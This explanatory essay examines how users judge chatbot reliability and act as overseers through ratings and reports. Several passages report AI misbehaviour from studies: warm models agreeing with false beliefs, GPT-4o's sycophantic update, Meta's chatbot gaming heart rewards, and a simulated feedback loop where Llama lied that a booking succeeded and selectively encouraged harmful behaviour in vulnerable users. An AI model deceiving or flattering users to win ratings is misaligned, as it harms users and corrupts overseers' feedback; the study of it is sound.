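People's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.030), though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9 times. For right answers, the odds were 1.9 times as high (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the two increases are nearly the same, so warmth probably made people somewhat more likely to agree whether or not the chatbot was right. This would also explain why warmth had no significant effect on their overall accuracy, since the chatbot was right half the time.

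Warmth didn't significantly change how often people checked, either. Checking depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none, and people who generally trusted chatbots checked less. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and three of those counted it in the chatbot's favour and four against.

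In this experiment, warmth was unrelated to accuracy by design, because the researchers had rewritten the same answers in a friendlier style. Warmth would be a misleading cue if making a chatbot warmer also made it less accurate.

### Training a model to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer responses. On questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warmer models had error rates that were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models.

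The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a mistaken belief. In one example, a user felt down and thought the Earth was flat. The warm model sympathized and agreed, while the original corrected the user without offering sympathy.

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the larger models on direct, concise and unemotional ("cold") versions of the same responses. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. This suggests that warmth caused the errors, although cold and warm responses may differ in other ways.

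Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original responses and once with warm versions. The table shows their results, averaged across the three models, on question sets that Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

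| Average accuracy | Before training | Original responses | Warm responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

The models lost about as much accuracy when the training didn't change the tone. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between rambling conversations and short factual questions.

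This objection is strong for small models but weaker for the larger ones, which Shi and colleagues didn't train. They also used almost ten times as many conversations, so the training had more opportunity to do damage. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was the only model that got noticeably worse on a test of general knowledge, which suggests that small models are easier to damage. Training the larger models on the original responses would be the most direct way to settle the question.

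Some of Shi and colleagues' other results do suggest that warmth itself can make a model less reliable. When they trained the small models on 4,803 examples that were closer to the test questions, accuracy mostly held up. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell by 9 to 23 points in all three models when every example was warm. When the tone varied by subject, with warmth only for emotional support, honesty fell by 6 to 8 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third.

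Instructions can make a model warmer without any training. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every answer, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. It scored best when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. The instructions to be warm in every answer raised Llama 3.1 8B's maths score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt led it to work through the problems.

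The link between warmth and agreeing with users also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 open-weight models. The agreeable persona made some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, much more sycophantic, but made little difference to others, such as GPT-OSS 20B. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), adjusting a model's internal activations to make it less sycophantic also made it less warm. Developers who reduce sycophancy may therefore have trouble keeping a model warm.

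Developers may also add warmth unintentionally. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, though they didn't test this. AI judges may contribute too. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' comparisons, AI judges chose the more flattering, agreeable version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

If warmth training does cause errors, a warm tone is a sign of lower reliability for someone choosing between chatbots, though many readers would find it reassuring. Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong and a warmer version gets 27.4% wrong. Among equal numbers of answers from each, wrong answers are about 1.2 times as likely as right ones to have a warm tone. This likelihood ratio makes warmth only weak evidence of an error.

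A user of only one chatbot can't make that comparison. If every answer is equally warm, the tone doesn't help pick out the wrong ones. If the warmth varies, friendlier answers could be less reliable, but none of these studies compared warmer and cooler answers from the same model. The nearest evidence is that the gap between Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models and the originals widened from 7.4 to 11.9 points when users said they were sad.

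## Asking again and checking elsewhere

Some rules of thumb require the user to do more than read the answer, such as asking the chatbot again or looking the answer up. These take longer, but they can turn up evidence that the answer doesn't contain.

### How repeated answers can expose a guess

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. When a model has learned a fact well, one answer is usually far more probable than the others and keeps coming up. When it is guessing, several answers may be about equally probable, and the answer changes when the question is repeated.

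*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two automatic versions of this check. SelfCheckGPT collects several answers and looks for contradictions between them. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. It can detect only some false answers, mainly those that change from one attempt to the next.

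Suppose a chatbot has learned the answers to 80% of the questions it gets, and gives the right answer to those 95% of the time. On the other 20%, its most common wrong answer comes up 40% of the time and six other wrong answers come up 10% of the time each. If a user asks every question three times, the chance that all three answers match is 86% (0.95³) when the chatbot has learned the answer and 7% (0.4³ + 6 × 0.1³) when it hasn't.

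Further training then makes the chatbot's answers less varied without changing its knowledge, so its most common wrong answer comes up 95% of the time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three matching answers when it knows | 86% | 86% |
| Three matching answers when it doesn't know | 7% | 86% |
| Likelihood ratio of three matching answers | 0.08 | 1 |
| Matching answers that are wrong | 2% | 20% |

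Three matching answers were good evidence that the chatbot was right before the training, but they are no evidence afterwards. A user who learned the rule earlier will still find them reassuring. Asking more often barely helps, since even ten repeats would all give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. These calculations assume that the user starts a new chat each time. Within one chat, the model's earlier answer is part of the text it is continuing, so the repeats aren't independent.

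### Less variety after training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this narrowing in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The two finished assistants kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety.

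The variety of wording stayed the same or increased. A user who asks again may therefore get a differently worded answer that makes the same claim, and mistake it for a second opinion.

Imitation training caused more of the loss of variety than preference training did. In the assistant that reasons step by step, imitation removed 62% of the base model's variety and preference optimisation another 4 points. The imitation data for this assistant came from only two other AI models, which may explain the size of the loss. In the assistant that answers directly, imitation removed 38% and preference optimisation another 23 points. When the developers skipped both stages and applied only reinforcement learning to the base model, the model kept 93% of its variety.

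Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. On school maths problems, the base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the reasoning assistant on 93%. If training narrows a model's outputs to the right answer, users have less need to ask again.

But training can also make a wrong answer more stable. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, shuffling the options. The base model's choice changed with the order, but the tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

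Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted errors of this kind in *The Alignment Paradox*. They put about 22,000 factual questions to base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and looked for wrong answers to which the model assigned a probability of at least 95%. The base models each gave 38 to 104 such answers, and the tuned models each gave 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. When the researchers drew ten more answers to the same questions, 68.4% of the tuned models' confident errors kept coming back.

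The chat format explains only part of the increase. In a comparison of three models, the tuned versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base versions when both got bare prompts. But confident errors were only about 5–16% of the tuned models' mistakes, so asking again might expose many of the others.

### What agreement is worth

Researchers have had very different results using repetition to detect errors in tuned models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for tuned ones, close to guessing. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 on its own set of questions. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports 0.69 and 0.89 for two small tuned models on trivia, but the models answered only 12 and 5 of the 200 questions correctly, so these figures are very uncertain.

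The type of question probably explains some of the difference. Ganesh and colleagues found that models' errors were stable on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but unstable on Med-HALT, a medical question set. On Med-HALT, models changed their answers to more than half of the questions when the researchers presented them differently. Asking again works better on the medical questions than on common misconceptions, because a model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it.

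*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. The students asked each question 50 times. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

These figures imply that about 71% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers and 83% of its right ones reached 80% agreement. The likelihood ratio is 0.85, so consistency was as weak a sign of a correct answer as a missing hedge was in Sadi and colleagues' data. Inconsistency was a somewhat better warning, since wrong answers were about 1.7 times as likely as right ones to fall short of 80% agreement. That ratio was about 2.3 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

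GPT-4.1 is now old, but Ding found a similar pattern in a test of newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but no more accurate, and 36% of its consistent answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's. The test used only 48 questions, and a few of the GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys.

Open questions give similar results. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers to each question from five commercial models and grouped them by meaning. On hard factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer made up 83.5% of its replies on average but was right only 48.2% of the time. Even so, agreement among answers was usually a better guide than asking the model how sure it was, coming closer to the model's actual accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of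 model and question set.

A user who prefers the more consistent chatbot may therefore choose badly. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares models on a list of dangerous clinical mistakes by presenting each situation in different ways. Among models with equal benchmark scores, the more consistent ones repeated the mistakes more often. Within a model, consistency on a topic didn't predict where the mistakes would be.

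People seem to benefit from seeing an AI's repeated answers disagree. In *One vs. Many*, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed 252 people one or several AI answers. Those who saw inconsistent answers thought the AI was less capable but understood the material better.

### Changing the question

A user can learn more by changing the question than by repeating it. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same answer in every order on only 56% of them. Some of its consistency had come from the option's position in the list. Rewording an open question may expose similar instability, but if the chatbot searches the web, a new wording can also bring up different pages.

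The user can also ask about the opposite claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and the user can see this without knowing any arithmetic. When two models both accepted a false claim, both also accepted its true opposite in 30–78% of cases, depending on the set-up. The check misses errors where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

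Simply challenging the chatbot works badly. Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that models often back down when a user objects, so an apology is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong. When Huang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B reconsider its answers in a second turn, this removed only 4.9% of its confident errors, and the model abandoned 18.6% of its correct answers.

### Two sources with the same mistake

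Agreement between two sources is good evidence only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each accept 20% of the false claims they see. If their errors are independent, both will accept a given false claim only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their errors are correlated, the figure is higher. Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula:

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

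where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With p₁ and p₂ at 20% and ρ at 0.36, the two chatbots accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time, more than twice as often as independent ones would.

The value of 0.36 is the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues found between models from the same family when they read the models' verdicts from internal activations. For models from different families, it was 0.26. In the example, switching to another family would lower shared acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. For the real models, shared acceptance fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it did not fall. A user who gets a second opinion from a different company's chatbot gains less than they might expect. Choosing the more accurate chatbot would often help more, since p₁ and p₂ matter as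 much as ρ.

In the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. Most users would encounter a lower rate, because the researchers paired each false claim with a true one, so half the claims were false.

Other comparisons show shared errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed 14 questions and picked the same wrong option on ten of them. Chance and the models' habits would explain about five of those matches.

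*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three chatbots with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

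### Search results and machine-written pages

Someone who checks a chatbot's answer with a web search may now see an AI summary at the top of the page, which can repeat the chatbot's error or introduce a new one. Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* describes a search from May 2024 in which Google's AI Overview presented a satirical answer as fact. The featured snippet, an extract that Google displays from a single page, did the same, so comparing the two would have seemed to confirm the answer. The snippet made its source clear, while AI Overviews often listed several links without showing which one supported which statement.

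A web page that publishes a chatbot's reply causes the same problem but is harder to notice. A reader who checks their own chatbot's answer against that page is asking much the same system twice. None of these experiments measured how often this happens, but the correlations between models suggest it would matter even if the page came from a different company's chatbot.

Counting the pages that repeat a claim is a poor way to check it. It is better to trace the claim to a source that doesn't depend on a chatbot, such as a court record, a dataset or a drug's official label. Pages from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are less likely to be machine-written, although they may be out of date. The advice to trace a claim to its origin is older than chatbots, because two human-written articles can also share an error if both copied the same press release.

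Search helps despite these problems. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a 2025 study by Nahar and colleagues in which people with access to external search results were significantly better at detecting hallucinations.

### Checks that a wrong answer is unlikely to pass

The best checks are hard for a wrong answer to pass, however well the model wrote it. Reading the cited passage is one, because the model can't change what the source says. Illingworth estimates that this takes about two minutes per figure. It catches invented and misread sources, but not an accurate citation of a bad study or a one-sided selection of good ones.

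Checking code by running it takes longer, and how well it works depends on the tests. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had ten minutes per program and used mostly simple tests, and they accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. A program that fails on 2% of ordinary inputs will pass ten ordinary tests 82% of the time. If those failures all occur when a list is empty, a single test with an empty list will find the fault. Testing difficult cases, such as empty lists, repeated values and very large numbers, is therefore more useful than adding easy tests, but the user has to think of those cases.

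Recomputing a figure often takes less than a minute and exposes arithmetic mistakes and percentages that don't fit the totals beside them. It can't expose a wrong starting number, and readers can't recompute a lone figure such as the 27% in Illingworth's summary.

The user can also ask a person who gains nothing from the answer, such as a pharmacist rather than a company selling a supplement. A knowledgeable person can notice missing context that checking links or calculations would not reveal. But experts make mistakes too. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which medical trainees identified AI hallucinations with only 55% accuracy, and 44.2% in complex cases. The person may also ask a chatbot before replying, which would make their opinion less independent than it looks.

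The cost of a check depends on how often it finds something:

minutes per error found = minutes per check / share of answers that are wrong.

If 20% of answers are wrong and a two-minute check catches every error, a user finds one error for every ten minutes of checking, on average. If 2% are wrong, each error takes 100 minutes to find. As chatbots improve, users will find checking less rewarding, even if the remaining errors are just as harmful. Spending 100 minutes to catch a wrong drug dose may be worthwhile, but few people would do it for trivia. Users can save time by checking only the claim their decision depends on.

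### Teaching people to check

Web literacy lessons long had students use checklists to see whether a page looked professional, named an author, gave a date or had a respectable address. In a study published in 2019, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group with a conservative social agenda. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did.

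The historians and students tended to stay on the page and were often misled by its logo, address and scholarly appearance. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The study compared people with different jobs, so it doesn't show that anyone can learn the method. Wineburg, McGrew and colleagues tested that in a later study of 499 high-school students. Those who had six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading improved more at judging online sources than those who had their usual classes.

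Lateral reading needs some adjustment for chatbots, because looking up the company that made the chatbot does little to help the user judge one answer. The user has to look up the claim or the source the chatbot cites instead. Shoufan and Esmaeil recommend teaching students to do this but did not test it.

Trials with AI users have had mixed results. In 2025, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some high-school students a short text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, some of them wrong. Students in the study accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make students reject more of the correct suggestions.

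Some lessons in judging news have had a similar side effect. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a trial by Lyons, King and Kaphingst in which a lesson in health media literacy made US adults more sceptical of both inaccurate and accurate cancer news. General scepticism can do more harm than good when most answers are right. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and a lesson lowers the share of answers people accept by 10 percentage points, for right and wrong answers alike. For every 100 answers, they would avoid two errors but reject eight correct answers they would otherwise have accepted.

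A lesson can also raise people's knowledge of AI without making their trust more accurate. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants either role-played a language model being trained or did a control activity. The role-play group later scored 55.2 on AI literacy and the control group scored 51.4, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. But trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 after the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the control activity. These scores don't show whether anyone got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

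In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants relied on inconsistent answers 62% of the time overall, but 57% of the time if they had watched a short video presenting language models as machines. The video had little effect on reliance in general, so it seems to have made people more responsive to inconsistency as a warning sign without making them distrust every answer. It couldn't help with wrong answers that were consistent.

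Developers could instead design chatbots so that people practise checking as they use them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which 552 US adults practised judging ten health claims. One group saw the AI's answer before the evidence, another saw the evidence first, and a third practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims from evidence cards, without AI.

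Seeing the evidence first did not help. The evidence-first group's odds of a correct judgement were 0.79 times those of the answer-first group, with a plausible range from 0.62 to 1.00. If the answer-first group had been right 70% of the time, the evidence-first group would have been right about 65%. The AI's practice answers were always correct, so participants could not learn from catching a mistake.

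The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), which reports that a lesson in AI literacy improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. The contrast with Puppart and Aru's result suggests that the content of a lesson matters, but the two studies measured different things.

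## Ordinary users as overseers

Users oversee chatbots in three ways, whether or not they realise it. They decide whether to rely on an answer, and checking it first protects only them. They also report faults and rate answers, and developers use such complaints and ratings to find faults in their chatbots and to train new versions.

Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer has to spot the errors that matter for their purpose. Someone reporting a fault has to notice that something went wrong and describe it well enough for the developer to find it. Rating an answer with a thumbs-up takes only a second, but it requires the hardest judgement of the three, which is whether the chatbot should give more answers like it, including to people with other questions.

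Missed errors also do more damage when users rate answers than when they report errors. Suppose a chatbot makes a false claim that only one user in 100 would spot. If 300 people see it, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). One clear report may be enough, because the developer can check it. But if everyone who missed the error gives the answer a thumbs-up, about 99% of its ratings will be positive. The 95% figure assumes that people notice errors independently. If nobody would recognise the mistake, a larger audience doesn't help.

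### Looking for faults

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (2026), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues asked 254 people in the United States to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants could talk to it freely and flag any issues. They held 551 conversations, about two each, mostly on topics related to their everyday chatbot use.

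They often failed to find the issues they expected. Overall, they considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found anything. People who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an article about the study, participants often looked for obvious problems such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. Someone might confirm that the chatbot won't explain how to build a bomb and still miss a subtle social bias. Participants also treated a professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations as signs of reliability.

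A user who finds no fault in a chatbot has reason to trust it more, but how much more depends on how likely the test was to expose a fault. Suppose half of all chatbots have a certain bias. If a user's conversations would expose it 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance of bias only from 50% to 47%. If they would expose it 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 17%. Two conversations of trial and error are probably closer to the 10% test.

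Some of the expected faults may not have existed. Trusting the chatbot more after finding a fault is harder to justify, unless the fault was milder than the person had feared. Tolsdorf and colleagues think the chatbot's performance and usefulness impressed participants, who treated its output as reasoned rather than probabilistic.

Users also come across faults without looking for them. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) analysed Reddit discussions of seven chatbots and found that people raised problems of validity and reliability most often. Other concerns varied by product. For example, people discussed privacy more for Gemini and security more for Claude. Developers can use such posts to decide where to look, but they can't work out an error rate from them, since people post only about problems they have noticed and think worth mentioning.

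In a user audit, people examine a system together and report what they find. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) cites evidence that users discover harms specific to their communities that researchers and developers had overlooked. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system that lets users audit a model with others and send developers reports they can act on. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes having AI agents help users probe for failures. The agents could make up for users' lack of a testing strategy, but they may share some of the chatbot's blind spots.

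*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* points out that audits of this kind mostly find harms that people experience as unpleasant. A convincing wrong answer may not feel unpleasant. The paper also warns that audits can miss harms that arise when a chatbot adapts to the person using it. A second auditor who asks the same question may get a different answer.

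### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on the heart emojis that users attached to its messages. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to train versions of Llama 3 70B.

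They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version that gave the heart reward the most weight received 28% more hearts than a version trained without that reward, or about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. But its score from the helpfulness reward model was 16% lower. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score was about 4% lower.

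The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also said goodbye more often. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The share of the chatbot's responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained hardest on hearts. In some conversations it said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still writing.

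Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how many hearts users gave. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for improving tone and style. Their study is the best evidence from a commercial chatbot that training on users' approval changes the cues they see. It doesn't show that any cue reversed, because they didn't report how accuracy varied with tone.

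### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the problem. This is its early assessment of an update with several changes, and it didn't publish a comparison without the thumbs data, so the ratings are a plausible contributor but haven't been shown to be the cause.

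OpenAI also relied on users' reactions when deciding whether to release the update. A small number of people had tried it in a live test and seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good too, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

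*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained after the release that the model had become fawning. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

Users' ratings had thus helped to get the update released, and their complaints then helped to get it withdrawn. The two groups of users differed in size, and people may only tire of flattery after a few days. But in a complaint, unlike a thumbs-up, users can also tell the developer what is wrong.

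### How a misleading cue can feed itself

A developer can train a new version of a chatbot on users' ratings of the current one, then repeat the process with ratings of the new version. If users keep misreading a cue, each round of training can make the cue more misleading.

Suppose a chatbot gives 800 answers on familiar subjects, 40 of them wrong, and 200 on obscure subjects, 100 of them wrong. It includes an exact figure in 60% of the familiar answers and 20% of the obscure ones. On familiar subjects, users recognise good answers with or without a figure. On obscure subjects they can't, so they approve 60% of the answers with a figure and 30% of those without one, whether the answers are right or wrong.

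In this invented example, each round of training triples the odds that an obscure answer includes a figure. Everything else, including the chatbot's accuracy, stays the same.

| | At first | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure answers with a figure | 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| All wrong answers with a figure | 31% | 48% | 67% | 79% |
| All right answers with a figure | 55% | 58% | 61% | 63% |
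| Likelihood ratio of a figure | 0.57 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Approval of obscure answers | 36% | 43% | 51% | 56% |

At first, a figure is a sign that an answer is right, but after two rounds it is a slight sign that the answer is wrong. Users still find it reassuring, so they approve more wrong answers than before, and those approvals go into the next round. A developer who looked only at approval would think the chatbot had improved on obscure subjects, where half of its answers are still wrong. The process slows once nearly every obscure answer has a figure, or if users discover their mistakes and change how they rate.

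Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a loop of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with AI models playing the users. They trained Llama 3 8B over repeated rounds on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

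In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, and their backgrounds described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and give everyone else appropriate advice. An average rating, or a test by a typical user, could easily miss this.

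The researchers tried to prevent the harm by having another AI model remove bad conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the support conversations. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.

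Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with people, and they acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. Their results show what a model can learn from exploitable ratings, but not how often commercial chatbots learn it. No study described here has followed a misleading cue through several rounds of training with real users.

### Warnings and disclaimers

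Developers can try to make users warier, which might improve their decisions and their ratings. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation in which a fictional chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. They first warned half of the participants that nobody knew where the chatbot's data came from and that its answers might be poor.

The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but by less than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More than half of the participants failed a check of whether they remembered what they had been told about the data, but excluding them didn't change the result.

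In a second experiment, 1,059 people read the same information, attributed to either the chatbot or a human scientist. They rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. So people do take the source into account, even though a general disclaimer about it made little difference.

The sunscreen information was correct, so a disclaimer that lowered its credibility would have made people's judgements worse. A notice on every answer, such as ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes, may prompt people to check, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

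More specific warnings have had larger effects. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a chatbot's advice. The 238 people who used it rated the advice's accuracy at 3.76 on average, compared with 4.91 among 250 people in a control group. Ratings fell in both groups after a debriefing, but people who had used the interface still intended to rely on the advice less (2.81 versus 3.63).

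The effect can also be limited to particular answers. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a tool warned people about risks as they used chatbots. Afterwards they saw the chatbots' answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust hardly changed. Of the 45 participants, 27 said they had become more cautious or less trusting even in conversations where the tool was off. Neither study shows that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

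A lower opinion of a chatbot doesn't always reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured what people thought of a flattering chatbot, whether they felt they had been right in a personal conflict, and whether they were willing to apologise. The labels changed only what people thought of the chatbot.

### Can public feedback count as oversight?

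One view is that users are too easily swayed for their feedback to count as oversight. The evidence supports this for ratings that people give right after reading an answer. Meta's heart predictor was poor at recognising factual answers, and OpenAI's live test missed a problem that was soon obvious. Williams and colleagues add that a model may mislead only a small minority, whose ratings barely affect the average.

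The opposing view is that millions of users will find faults that a laboratory misses, and the complaints about GPT-4o and the community-specific harms found in user audits support it. But Tolsdorf and colleagues' study shows that asking people to look for faults isn't enough. People can't report errors they don't notice, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the answers are right. Public reporting is therefore valuable as a supplement to expert testing, especially for faults that are obvious to the people affected.

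Defenders of public feedback also argue that people's ratings are more useful once they know how things turned out. Warren and colleagues collected trust ratings from 5,151 participants before and after revealing whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Beforehand, participants trusted right answers barely more than wrong ones. Afterwards, the difference was more than 20 times as large. If the ratings follow bell curves, the AUROC rose from about 0.52, barely better than chance, to about 0.91, which is very good. But the researchers had told participants whether the answer was correct, and a developer would first have to find that out.

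A related experiment used this idea in training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately is rating the outcome they expect, so a chatbot can improve its rating by making the outcome sound better than it will be. Exaggerating no longer helps the chatbot if the person rates the advice after learning the outcome.

The researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B. An AI evaluator judged one version's conversations immediately and the other's after seeing a simulated outcome. Then 200 people each used one of the assistants to look for a product with a required feature. They rated the assistant before and after learning whether what they had bought met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

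| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

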